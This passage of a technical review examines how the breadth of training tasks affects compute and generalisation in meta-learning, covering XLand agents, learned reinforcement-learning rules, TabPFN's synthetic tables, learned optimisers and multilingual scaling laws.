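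The larger pool probably helped by giving the agent less opportunity to memorise particular games and layouts. The curriculum ran each accepted task for 30 lifetimes of at least 75 steps, so 25 billion steps would cover at most about 11 million tasks, too few for either agent to use up even the smaller pool. However, tasks in the smaller pool reuse the same games and layouts more often. Over 11 million tasks, each game would appear about 220 times on average in the smaller pool, compared with 22 times in the larger one. The number of different games and layouts may therefore matter more than the total number of tasks.

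Another experiment held the number of tasks roughly constant and changed their variety. One group of agents trained in 4,000 layouts, and the other trained in a single empty room with 5,000 starting positions for the objects. Both groups had 50,000 games. In the empty room, performance began to fall once the agent's transformer had more than 42 million parameters. With varied layouts, it kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size tested. This suggests that a larger network needs more varied worlds to be worth its compute, but the evidence is indirect. The groups took different tests and learned from different teachers, so the team could not separate the effect of the worlds from that of the teachers.

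Larger networks also had trouble starting to learn. A 533-million-parameter agent trained from scratch did much worse than a 76-million-parameter one, but it outperformed the smaller agent when it spent its first 4 billion steps learning from a 76-million-parameter teacher. For a fixed budget of $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, the best size was about 141 million parameters, because larger agents could not train for enough steps within that budget. If only the FLOP used to update the network are counted, the larger agents still did better.

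Longer lifetimes required less compute than the formula might suggest. Agents that trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. The team raised the training maximum to 24 trials but kept the total at 50 billion steps, so the agents had fewer but longer lifetimes. They adapted better in later trials, especially when the team also extended their memory to reach four times further back by storing only some of the steps, which took little extra computation. The resulting agents continued to adapt for over 30 minutes. $T$ rose while $M$ fell, and total compute hardly changed.

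### The comparison with people

The team also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand and gave them to 100 people. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and general mechanics, then had one, two, three, five or eight trials on each test task. Both the agent and the people improved with more trials, and on most tasks the agent improved at least as steeply as the people did. This is the basis for the claim that the agent adapts on a human timescale.

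Two details weaken the comparison. Some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The team also used performance on these hand-made tasks to choose the training settings for its best agent, so that agent's scores on them may be somewhat too high, even though the tasks were not in the training data.

On some tasks, people and the agent performed very differently. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. People solved this, but the agent didn't. The agent also solved a task that people couldn't, in which the player has to combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any off the edge. The team thinks people failed because the task demands such precise control.

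Situations that require a spacer are extremely rare in XLand, but its rules can generate them, so the task is closer to the rare tasks that Li and Teng analysed than to an out-of-family task. The agent had almost no practice using one object to move another, while people have had plenty outside the game. The team also showed the agent human demonstrations of some tasks. These sometimes helped a great deal but could not overcome the limits of what it had trained on.

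All of these tests took place inside XLand. The agent's inputs include XLand's goals and rules in a special code, so it could not play an Atari game without modification.

### Learning the update rule

A different kind of meta-learning can transfer between unrelated games because it learns the rule for training a network instead of a network that plays. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) found such a rule by training only on toy environments, and agents that learned with it reached non-trivial scores on Atari games. *Discovering general reinforcement learning algorithms with adversarial environment design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied how the choice of training environments affects a rule's performance in new ones. Its training curriculum favoured grid worlds where the rule fell furthest behind a reference algorithm.

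The largest project of this kind is DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025. Training has an unusual structure:

1. Many agents play different games. Each agent has its own network, which outputs probabilities for actions and a set of predictions. Nobody specifies what the predictions should mean.
2. A separate network, the teacher, reads each agent's actions, rewards and predictions. It outputs targets for both the actions and the predictions.
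3. Each agent updates its network towards these targets.
4. The outer loop differentiates through the updates and adjusts the teacher so that the agents earn more reward.

To test the finished rule, researchers freeze the teacher and use it to train new agents from scratch. An inner lifetime here is an agent's whole training run, which lasts between 20 and 200 million steps. Google DeepMind's *disco rl* page lists several methods that reduce the memory needed to differentiate through so many updates, including recomputing some results instead of storing them.

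One version, Disco57, trained on 57 Atari games. According to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it beat earlier hand-designed rules on Atari and worked on benchmarks it had not trained on, including Procgen, the survival game Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack. A second version, Disco103, trained on 103 more diverse environments and did better. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes it as matching or beating human-designed methods on Atari, Procgen and Crafter.

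According to Gaspard (2026) in *GREMLIN*, Disco57 reached its best reported rule after about 600 million steps per game, or about 34 billion in all, and Disco103 used 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours.

The improvement from 57 environments to 103 is good evidence that a broader collection can produce a better rule. But Disco103's environments were also more varied, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of number from that of variety. It also doesn't show whether Disco57 could have matched Disco103 with more training on its original games.

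### Randomly generated games

Designing 103 games by hand takes a lot of work, and Gaspard tested whether random neural networks could replace them. In each of his games, the state is a list of 32 numbers, and a network with random weights determines how that state changes after each of four possible actions. Half of the reward depends on agreeing with a randomly generated strategy, and half on the state that follows. An episode lasts 128 steps.

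He first trained a standard algorithm, Double DQN, on each candidate game and kept only those in which it clearly beat constant or repeating patterns of actions. From the first 48 that passed, he selected 16. The teacher then trained with the DiscoRL procedure for 225 million steps, about 150 times fewer than Disco57, and used about 616 GPU-hours.

On four new games from the same generator, agents that learned with the resulting rule scored 96% of the way from random play to DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm. The table gives average scores on six games that people designed. Its last column shows how far the GREMLIN rule's score moved from the untrained rule's score towards DQN's.

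| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN | Gap closed by GREMLIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 | 65% |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 | 62% |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 27% |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 | 19% |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 | 49% |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 | 37% |

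Training on random games improved the rule in all six cases, but on average it closed only 43% of the gap. Learning was also unreliable, which the averages don't show. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34, well below agents with the untrained rule.

Human-designed games differ from the random ones in several ways that could explain the drop. An Atari episode can last 27,000 decisions, and rewards are often sparse. In Acrobot, the agent has to build up momentum before its actions bring any benefit. The random games give some reward or penalty at every step, so the teacher may have had little training on long-delayed rewards. Gaspard says the remaining gap could come from too little variety, too little training or both. He ran the discovery process only once, so it isn't known how often it would succeed.

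According to *ICR-RL* (2025), OmniRL takes the randomised-world approach further by training a transformer on a vast number of generated worlds with random rules and rewards. The transformer then adapts from memory alone. OmniRL only works in worlds with a finite list of states and actions, which rules out tasks such as controlling a robot arm with continuous movements.

### More kinds of task or more samples of each

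Someone with enough compute for a million lifetimes could divide them among 1,000 tasks with 1,000 lifetimes each, or among 100,000 tasks with ten each. The best split depends on how much more experience a system would need to learn new tasks equally well if it trained on half as many tasks.

None of these studies measured that rate. Measuring it would mean training systems with many combinations of the two quantities, testing them all on the same new tasks and finding which combinations perform equally well. The Adaptive Agents Team compared two pools after the same number of steps, which shows that the larger pool was better but not how much longer the agents would have needed to train on the smaller one. Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of levels widely, but they also kept the amount of training fixed, and adding levels to a game does not add new kinds of problem. Gaspard proposes,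 but did not run, a comparison between returning to a fixed set of games and supplying new ones for the same number of steps.

Samples and tasks may not trade off at a constant rate. Below the task-diversity threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, no number of extra samples could have made up for the missing tasks, but above it, each could partly substitute for the other.

Random programs, like those Grau-Moya and colleagues generated, would allow a cleaner measurement. An experimenter could train networks on sequences from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 programs, varying the number of sequences in each case. Testing every network on the same new data would show how many extra sequences make up for having one fewer program. To apply the result to games, the experimenter would still have to work out how many random programs are equivalent to one new Atari game.

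## Results on images, tables and learned optimisers

A program can generate tables of data as easily as game levels, and learning from a table takes much less computation than learning a game. Tables are therefore a good candidate for a wide task family that needs little compute. Meta-learning has been tried for longer on image classification, but the results have been more discouraging because ordinary transfer learning does so well there. Learned optimisers are harder still, because each task is a full training run for another network.

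### Few-shot image classification

Few-shot classification works like the animal example in section 1. In each episode, a system gets a handful of labelled pictures of each new class (the support set) and then labels other pictures of the same classes (the query set). With five classes, random guessing is right 20% of the time on average. Meta-learners usually train on similar episodes made from other classes.

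All MiniImageNet episodes come from one collection of everyday photographs. Meta-Dataset is broader and draws on ten collections, including images of aircraft, fungi, traffic signs and handwritten characters. VTAB, a benchmark from research on transfer learning, has 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. Some of the tasks are far from ordinary object recognition, such as classifying medical images or judging distances in a simulated scene.

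*A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches* (Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) combined the Meta-Dataset and VTAB benchmarks. After removing overlaps, it kept eight Meta-Dataset collections and 18 VTAB tasks for testing. It compared several meta-learners, including a variant of MAML, with Big Transfer (BiT), which trains a large network to classify photographs and then fine-tunes it on each new task.

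On average, BiT did better than the meta-learners on Meta-Dataset, a meta-learning benchmark, even when it had trained only on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet. The meta-learners trained on Meta-Dataset struggled on VTAB because their many training episodes had not prepared them for very different tasks.

The systems compared here differed in scale. The biggest BiT model trained on 300 million photographs, while most meta-learners used small networks and small images. Training on episodes makes it hard to use larger networks and images. A support set in Meta-Dataset can have up to 500 images, and the system has to process them together, so engineers can't simply divide them among chips as they would an ordinary batch. Part of the meta-learners' disadvantage therefore came from the difficulty of scaling up their training method. The details of fine-tuning also mattered, since two transfer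 methods with the same network and image size had different strengths.

BiT's largest version did no better than the much smaller meta-learners on Omniglot (handwritten characters) or QuickDraw (quick sketches). For the larger networks, increasing the image resolution even lowered accuracy on both. One likely reason BiT had no advantage is that photographs give little practice with line drawings. Meta-Dataset includes other Omniglot and QuickDraw classes for training, and a few thousand drawings may help more on these tests than a hundred times more photographs.

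In *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023), Miranda and colleagues returned to the question by comparing MAML and pretraining on 21 benchmarks. They used the same network and optimiser for both methods and trained each until it stopped improving. On average, pretraining did better where the diversity coefficient was low, and MAML did better where it was high. Both differences were small by the usual statistical standards, and the coefficient has the problems described in section 2, so this is weak evidence that a wider family favours meta-learning.

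### A meta-learner that also handles text and sound

More recent meta-learners leave most of the work of seeing to a pretrained network. Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026), in *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, trained a system called TAIL on ImageNet and two other large groups of image tasks, one of them medical. It works as follows:

1. A frozen encoder, trained beforehand by others, turns each picture into a list of numbers.
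2. TAIL shuffles the positions in this list at random, so that it can't come to rely on what a particular position means.
3. It gives each class in the episode a random code from a large dictionary and attaches the code to the support pictures of that class.
4. A transformer reads the support and query pictures together and predicts the missing codes. Its weights stay fixed on new tasks.

TAIL can process text or sound with the same transformer if the image encoder is replaced with one for that type of data. The table compares TAIL with two simple methods that use the same encoders. One fits a linear classifier to the support set, and the other assigns each query to the class whose average embedding is nearest. The figures are accuracies in percent, with five examples per class.

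| Test | Guessing | Linear classifier | Nearest average | TAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 20 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 98.5 |
| Blood cells | 20 | 68.4 | 69.8 | 85.0 |
| Paintings | 20 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 63.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 20 | 25.1 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Film reviews (text) | 50 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.6 |
| Music genres (sound) | 20 | 38.0 | 54.7 | 55.3 |

TAIL's improvement is large on blood cells, a collection it had not trained on. On text and sound, it does only about as well as the nearest average, which involves no meta-learning. Still, a transformer trained only on images works there, while GPICL, the earlier method of Kirsch and colleagues, scored no better than guessing on both. But the encoders must supply most of the knowledge of text and sound. None of the methods learned much about chest X-rays.

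Woerner and colleagues also replaced the image encoder with a much weaker one at test time, without retraining TAIL. They report that TAIL's advantage grew, which is true against the linear classifier but not against the nearest average. With one example per class, TAIL's mean lead over the nearest average on unfamiliar image collections fell from about 10 percentage points to 7.

TAIL can also handle more classes than it saw in training. After training on episodes with at most five classes, it beat the other methods on episodes with up to about 70 classes, but the two simple methods did better above that. A version trained with up to 50 classes stayed ahead of the simple methods up to 100 classes, the most tested. Broadening the training in this one respect therefore helped, but it was practical only because TAIL processes all the queries in one pass. GPICL and a similar method became impractical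 to train at around 20 classes.

The image results don't isolate the compute needed for greater breadth. TAIL trains on a fairly wide family of tasks, but it starts from encoders whose separate pretraining took a lot of compute. A full estimate would have to divide that compute among all the systems that use the same encoders.

### TabPFN and its synthetic tables

A typical table problem is to predict which patients will return to hospital, given a spreadsheet with one row per patient and columns such as age and blood pressure. For about 20 years, the best general method was gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. An engineer trains a new set of trees for every table and often spends hours tuning the settings.

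Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, replaced this procedure with a transformer called TabPFN, which learns a new table in context. They trained it only on synthetic tables:

1. A program picks the size and difficulty of a table at random.
2. It draws a random causal graph, a set of variables with arrows showing which ones influence which.
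3. It fills the graph with random noise and computes each variable from those that point to it, using small neural networks, decision trees or rounding into categories.
4. It chooses some variables as columns and one as the target, then adds complications such as missing values.
5. It hides the target in some of the rows. The transformer reads the rest of the table, predicts the hidden values and updates its weights to lower the error.

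Once TabPFN is trained, a user gives it a real table with some labelled and some unlabelled rows. It fills in the missing labels in a single pass, with no change to its weights. In section 1's terms, the rows of the table are the experience in one inner lifetime. TabPFN's predictions approximate Bayesian inference, and the program that generated its training tables determines which relationships count as likely.

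Each training run used around 100 million synthetic tables and took two weeks on eight RTX 2080s, which are consumer graphics cards from 2018. That is 2,688 GPU-hours, or about a tenth of a GPU-second per table. At the cards' highest low-precision speed, a run would have used at most about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly a third of the compute in the main run of DeepMind's Adaptive Agent.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression tables of real data, with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On each table they gave the best method a score of 1 and the worst 0. For classification, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with its default settings, against 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest tree method. After up to four hours of tuning for each method, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822. TabPFN also led on regression, by 0.968 to 0.875 after tuning, though CatBoost won on some individual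 tables. These scores are relative, so the gap in accuracy on a typical table may be much smaller than the gap in scores. TabPFN was also much faster, taking 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest other methods tuned for four hours.

TabPFN is the best evidence so far that training on a well-chosen family can take little compute. The random programs that Grau-Moya and colleagues used also form a very wide family, but training on them helped transformers only slightly with ordinary algorithmic tasks. TabPFN's designers instead concentrated on relationships they expected to find in real tables. Their program generates only synthetic tables, but many real tables evidently resemble these closely enough for the training to carry over.

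### Widening the family of tables

The first TabPFN handled only small tables of numbers and had trouble with categorical data, as *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes. Later versions accept much larger tables and more kinds of data. The figures below come from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, which develops the model. Where a version has separate models for classification and regression, the table gives the size of the classification model.

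| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (the 2025 *Nature* paper) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

The developers widened the family of synthetic tables at the same time. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists new kinds of causal graph and new ways for variables to combine, along with tables whose rows change over time and tables whose test rows differ systematically from the labelled ones. Some additions correct a specific failure. For example, TabPFN-2.5 could fit ordinary sine waves but struggled with very rapid oscillations, so the developers added better oscillating functions to the generator, and TabPFN-3 learned to fit them. Training still fixes other limits, such as the maximum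 of 160 classes that TabPFN-3 can distinguish.

TabPFN-3 trained on more than 8 trillion tokens. If every token passed through all 53 million parameters, the rule of thumb would give about $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, around three times the upper limit for the 2025 version. The estimate is rough because TabPFN-3 compresses each row into a single vector before it compares rows. We also cannot attribute the increase to the wider family alone, since the tables and the network grew too. The gains in accuracy are hard to attribute for the same reason, as *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out for TabPFN v2, whose developers changed the family and the network design together.

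Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, separated some of these factors in more than 6,000 training runs. They trained simplified versions of TabPFN v2 on tables from one fixed generator, varying network size, amount of training, and the maximum numbers of rows and columns. They then identified the best runs for each compute budget.

As compute increased, the best runs used a wider range of table sizes, in both rows and columns. Letting the range grow with the budget worked better than fixing it, whether narrow or wide. A family that is too wide for a small budget can therefore be too narrow for a large one. This result concerns only the sizes of tables, not the kinds of relationship in them. Adding rows also lengthens the inner lifetime, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a wider range from that of a longer lifetime.

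Performance on synthetic tables only partly predicted performance on real ones. Extra compute was best split with more going to a larger network for new synthetic tables, and more to training data for real ones. Hog and colleagues also found that choosing the best runs by their results on only a few real tables overstates how well those runs will do on other tables. Reducing this bias to the level of ordinary noise took eight tables on one measure of performance and 20 on another.

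### Where tabular models still fail

Most benchmarks split a table at random, so the labelled rows and the test rows are alike. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) assembles 142 real tables, including many where a random split would be unrealistic. In a grouped task, for instance, the model learns from patients at some hospitals and predicts for patients at another. In a temporal task, it learns from past records and predicts later ones.

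The three models of this type they tested, including TabPFN-2.6, did best on small tables with random splits and were competitive on temporal tasks with up to 100,000 rows. Older methods, such as boosted trees and conventional neural networks, did better on grouped tasks and larger tables. Some of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, and this makes the unfavourable result more credible.

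TabPFN-3.5, from September 2026, was trained on synthetic tables that include grouped data. Prior Labs reports that its best version ranks first on all seven benchmarks it tested. The standard version leads its closest rival, Google's TabFM, by 84 Elo points on the TabArena benchmark, which corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. TabFM was also trained on synthetic tables, numbering in the hundreds of millions. Conventional networks with tuning and ensembling remain ahead on the grouped, temporal and very large tables of *Beyond IID*, though TabPFN-3.5 matches them on the grouped and temporal tables with up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs ran these tests itself, and for some grouped tables it gave its models the group labels, which departs slightly from the benchmark's procedure.

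Adding grouped tables to the generator probably helped on real grouped tables, but the network also changed between versions. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, a 2026 review that partly concerns the design of training data, concludes that no single generator is likely to cover the variety of real tables. Real data can fill some of the gaps. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports strong improvements from further training on real tables, and *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that a rival model, TabDPT, is competitive after large-scale training on real data.

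Long tables also require a lot of compute after training. TabPFN-3 takes about 107 seconds on an H100, a data-centre chip, to process a million labelled rows, and by default it combines eight such passes. Beyond about 128,000 rows, the time grows with the square of the number of rows. A long inner lifetime therefore adds compute to every new task as well as to training.

### Learned optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes in a network's weights. People designed plain gradient descent, AdamW and Muon by hand. AdamW, the usual choice for large networks, differs from plain gradient descent in that it keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set a different step for each weight. Muon, a more recent rule, adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole.

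A learned optimiser is a small neural network that takes the place of the rule. In a simple version called small_fc, which Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, use as one of their starting points, the network reads the gradient and its recent history for each weight. It outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, and the weight $\theta$ changes by

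$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda_1 d\, e^{\lambda_2 m},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are constants, usually 0.001. A task is to train some other network on some dataset, and the inner lifetime is that whole training run. If $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the optimiser, the outer loop looks for

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_{\tau}(\theta_n)\right],$$

the lowest total loss over the $N$ steps of a run, averaged over tasks.

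Differentiating through thousands of steps takes a lot of memory, and the resulting gradients can explode or vanish. Researchers therefore often estimate the gradient by nudging $\phi$ in a random direction and in the opposite direction, training the inner network for a short stretch with each version, and comparing the losses. Huang and colleagues use a method that works in stretches of 50 steps and keeps a running total of the nudges to account for effects that carry over from earlier stretches.

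The largest attempt was VeLO, which Luke Metz and colleagues at Google released in 2022. They trained it on a wide variety of tasks for about 4,000 TPU-months (2.9 million chip-hours), hoping it would work on new problems without tuning. It did less well on models and training runs far larger than those it was trained on. When Fady Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO independently in 2023, they found that it did need tuning for each problem and was neither faster nor reliably better than hand-designed optimisers.

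Two years later, Abhinav Moudgil and colleagues reported good results on unfamiliar tasks with Celo, a learned optimiser trained for 24 GPU-hours. VeLO took about 120,000 times as many chip-hours, though on different chips. Celo needed less compute because of a better network design and training procedure, which suggests that VeLO used far more than a useful learned optimiser requires.

### Longer runs and larger models

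A learned optimiser can work well for the first few hundred steps of a run and then fail, because small errors in its updates accumulate. The usual procedure trains it little on later steps, since every inner run starts from random weights. To address this, Huang and colleagues' method, ELO, stores the inner network from each run as it was when its loss was lowest, just before it stalled or began to get worse. Four times out of five, the next run starts from the stored network instead of from random weights. These runs train the optimiser on the later steps, where it tends to fail, without repeating the early ones.

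This made training unstable when used alone, because a barely trained optimiser will wreck a partly trained network. ELO therefore begins by imitating an expert, either AdamW or Muon. At first the expert makes all the updates, and the learned optimiser is trained to propose similar ones. The learned optimiser then gradually takes over the updates, and the outer loss shifts from imitation to the inner network's performance.

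Huang and colleagues trained their optimisers on very small tasks, using four collections of pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and inner networks with a few thousand parameters. They also applied random scaling factors between 0.001 and 1,000 to the tasks to add variety with little extra compute. Each optimiser took under seven hours to train on one H100. They then used the optimisers to train two standard image networks on full-sized ImageNet photographs for 50,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that the resulting networks classified correctly.

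| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| small_fc | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| small_fc with gradually longer runs | 71.9 | 67.7 |
| small_fc with ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |

All the learned optimisers in the table trained on the same four tiny tasks, but their scores on ViT-B/16 varied widely. The first, small_fc, reached 32%, less than half of AdamW's score. A better training method raised its score to 75%, and Celo2, which has a better design, reached 76% without that method. Celo2 builds in a step, similar to the one in Muon, that treats each weight matrix as a whole. The failure of small_fc therefore came mainly from its design and its lack of training on long runs, rather than from the narrow range of tasks.

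The task family may still be too narrow for larger models. Celo2 with ELO beat both AdamW and Muon when it trained language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it still beat AdamW and the original Celo2 but lost to Muon. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers generalise less well across model sizes than the best hand-designed ones. They think meta-training on a larger scale would help, but did not have the compute to try it.

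### Width, lifetime and task design

The training costs of these systems do not follow the number of tasks.

| System | Training tasks | One inner lifetime | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2025) | About 100 million synthetic tables | Reading one table | 2,688 GPU-hours |
| VeLO | A wide variety of training problems | A training run | About 2.9 million TPU-hours |
| ELO | Four collections of tiny pictures | A training run of thousands of steps | Under 7 GPU-hours |

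VeLO used about a thousand times as many chip-hours as TabPFN, although TabPFN trained on an enormous number of different tables. TabPFN's inner lifetimes take little compute because it reads all the rows of a table in parallel and gets feedback on every hidden value. A learned optimiser must run the steps of training one after another, and each step uses as much compute as the inner network requires. ELO kept the compute per step low by using very small inner networks. The length of a lifetime and the compute it takes therefore probably explain more of the difference in chip-hours between TabPFN and VeLO than width does, although no experiment has varied width and lifetime separately across these families.

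The systems' low compute use also depends on knowledge they did not have to learn for themselves. TAIL starts with pretrained encoders, and ELO learns first from AdamW or Muon. TabPFN's generator contains its designers' ideas about how real tables arise. The designers can correct a weakness by adding the right kind of synthetic table, as they did with rapid oscillations, but they must first notice the weakness and know how to generate such tables.

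## Language models trained on broad text and many environments

TabPFN's designers had to write a program to generate every kind of relationship they wanted in its training tables. Language models don't need such a program, because people have already written the recipes, court judgments, chess commentaries and bug reports they train on. The same loss applies to all of these documents, and in many of them a model must use the earlier parts to predict the later parts well.

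### Text prediction as implicit meta-learning

A fantasy novel might open with a glossary of an invented language in which *tor* means stone. If no other document contains this fact, a language model can't reliably predict the entry from its weights. When *tor* appears again a page later, a model that uses the glossary will predict the surrounding words better than one that doesn't. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that make the network find and use information from earlier in the same document. Such a network can also use the examples in a prompt.

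The training loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t} \log p_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right]$$

where $x$ is a document, $x_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $p_{\theta}$ is the probability that the model gives to that token after seeing the earlier ones. Each document acts as a task, and one pass through it is an inner lifetime. The procedure needs no separate evaluation data, since the model has to predict each token before it can learn from it.

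Feedback is also very frequent, since every token gives a training signal. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in stretches of 2,048, or roughly 150 million stretches. That is similar to the number of lifetimes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent had, which was between 56 million and 1.3 billion. GPT-3 used about 140 times as much compute, mainly because its network is much larger.

Some experiments support this account of where in-context learning comes from. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters. In-context learning emerged when the same characters came in bursts and when there were many rare ones. Text has both properties, since a person's name, for example, can appear many times in one article and almost nowhere else. Chen, Zhao and colleagues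 (2024) tested text directly in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*. They found pairs of phrases that follow a similar template within the same stretch of text and removed them from the training data. Accuracy at in-context learning fell by 51%, compared with 2% when they removed random text.

Neither experiment changed how many kinds of task the text contained. In-context learning may therefore not depend on the breadth of web text, and a much narrower collection with enough repeated templates might work as well.

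It is also unclear how much of the adaptation is learning. GPT-3 was trained on plenty of French, so three English words with their French translations may only indicate which task to perform. In that case, GPT-3 would be more like the memoriser than the estimator in the example of the three slopes. Its results on regression problems with made-up numbers are better evidence of learning, because the answers can't have been in its training data.

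Another limitation of text prediction is that the model's predictions don't affect which token comes next in the document, so training never rewards the model for seeking out information. A model could become very good at using the information it is given and still be bad at looking for information it lacks.

### How much data pretraining saves

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained some models on Python code from scratch, and others on English text first and then on the same code. The "effective data transferred" is the extra Python that a from-scratch model would have needed to match the pretrained model's loss. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, this was about 1,000 times the Python it was trained on.

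When Python was scarce, the effective data transferred, $D_T$, followed

$$D_T \propto D_F^{0.18}\, N^{0.38}$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of Python and $N$ is the number of parameters. Ten times as much Python raises $D_T$ by a factor of only 1.5, so the saving becomes small relative to the data on hand. A model ten times larger gets 2.4 times as much from the same pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues also found that pretraining could make small models slightly worse once they had a lot of Python.

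A more recent law extends the idea to many sources of data at once. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on text in more than 400 languages. For a model that has to predict one target language, they define the effective amount of data as

$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_i \tau_i\, S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}}).$$

$D_t$ is the number of tokens in the target language. Each $D_i$ is the number of tokens in one of three other languages that make up much of the training mixture, and $D_{\text{other}}$ covers the rest. The weights $\tau$ give the value of a token in another language relative to one in the target language. The function $S$ reduces the value of repeated text, because the model learns less from each additional pass.

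As an invented example, suppose a model trains on 10 billion tokens of Swahili, 20 billion of a related language with a weight of 0.3, and 100 billion of other languages with a weight of 0.05. If no tokens repeat, this data is worth $10 + 6 + 5 = 21$ billion tokens of Swahili.

The terms for other languages greatly improve the law's predictions. With the target language alone, the law predicted the losses of the largest multilingual models worse than a constant guess would have. With the other languages included as one group, it explained 89% of the variation. The separate weights helped most with mixtures not used to fit the law, where they raised the share of variation explained from 66% to 82%.

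Longpre and colleagues also measured how long the advantage of pretraining lasts. They took a 2-billion-parameter model pretrained on 1 trillion tokens in 420 languages, continued its training in a single language, and compared it with a model of the same size trained on that language from scratch. The pretrained model was ahead at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Larger models reach this crossover later, and the compute needed to reach it grows roughly as $N^{1.65}$. Since compute is $6ND$, doubling the size of the model multiplies the number of tokens needed by about 1.6.

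These figures leave out the pretraining compute, which is $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP by the rule of thumb. The saving on any one language shrinks to nothing by the crossover, which comes after a further 1.7 to $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, so the saving must be smaller than that amount. Pretraining therefore can't save compute overall unless at least four languages share it, and the true number is probably much higher.

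### What each added language costs

When engineers add languages to a model of fixed size, it tends to get worse at each of them, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. To measure the cost of avoiding this, Longpre and colleagues trained models with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters on mixtures of up to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each. They fitted the loss on a language as

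$$L = L_{\infty} + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D_t^{\beta}}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters, $D_t$ the number of tokens per language, and $L_{\infty}$ the loss that remains at any scale. The other letters are constants, with $\phi$ and $\psi$ the exponents on $K$. The fitted $\phi$ is positive (0.11), which means that covering more languages takes a larger model. The fitted $\psi$ is negative (−0.04), which means that each language needs less text of its own because it benefits from the others.

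If engineers multiply the number of languages by $r$ and want the same loss on each, they use the least compute by multiplying the parameters by $r^{\phi/\alpha}$ and the tokens per language by $r^{\psi/\beta}$. For four times as many languages, Longpre and colleagues report 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times total tokens, so it rises by a factor of $1.4 \times 2.74 \approx 3.8$. In general, it rises by a factor of $r^{0.97}$. The rows in this table for two and ten times as many languages follow from the same exponents.

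| Languages | Parameters | Tokens per language | Total tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 0.83 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 0.69 times | 2.7 times | 3.8 times |
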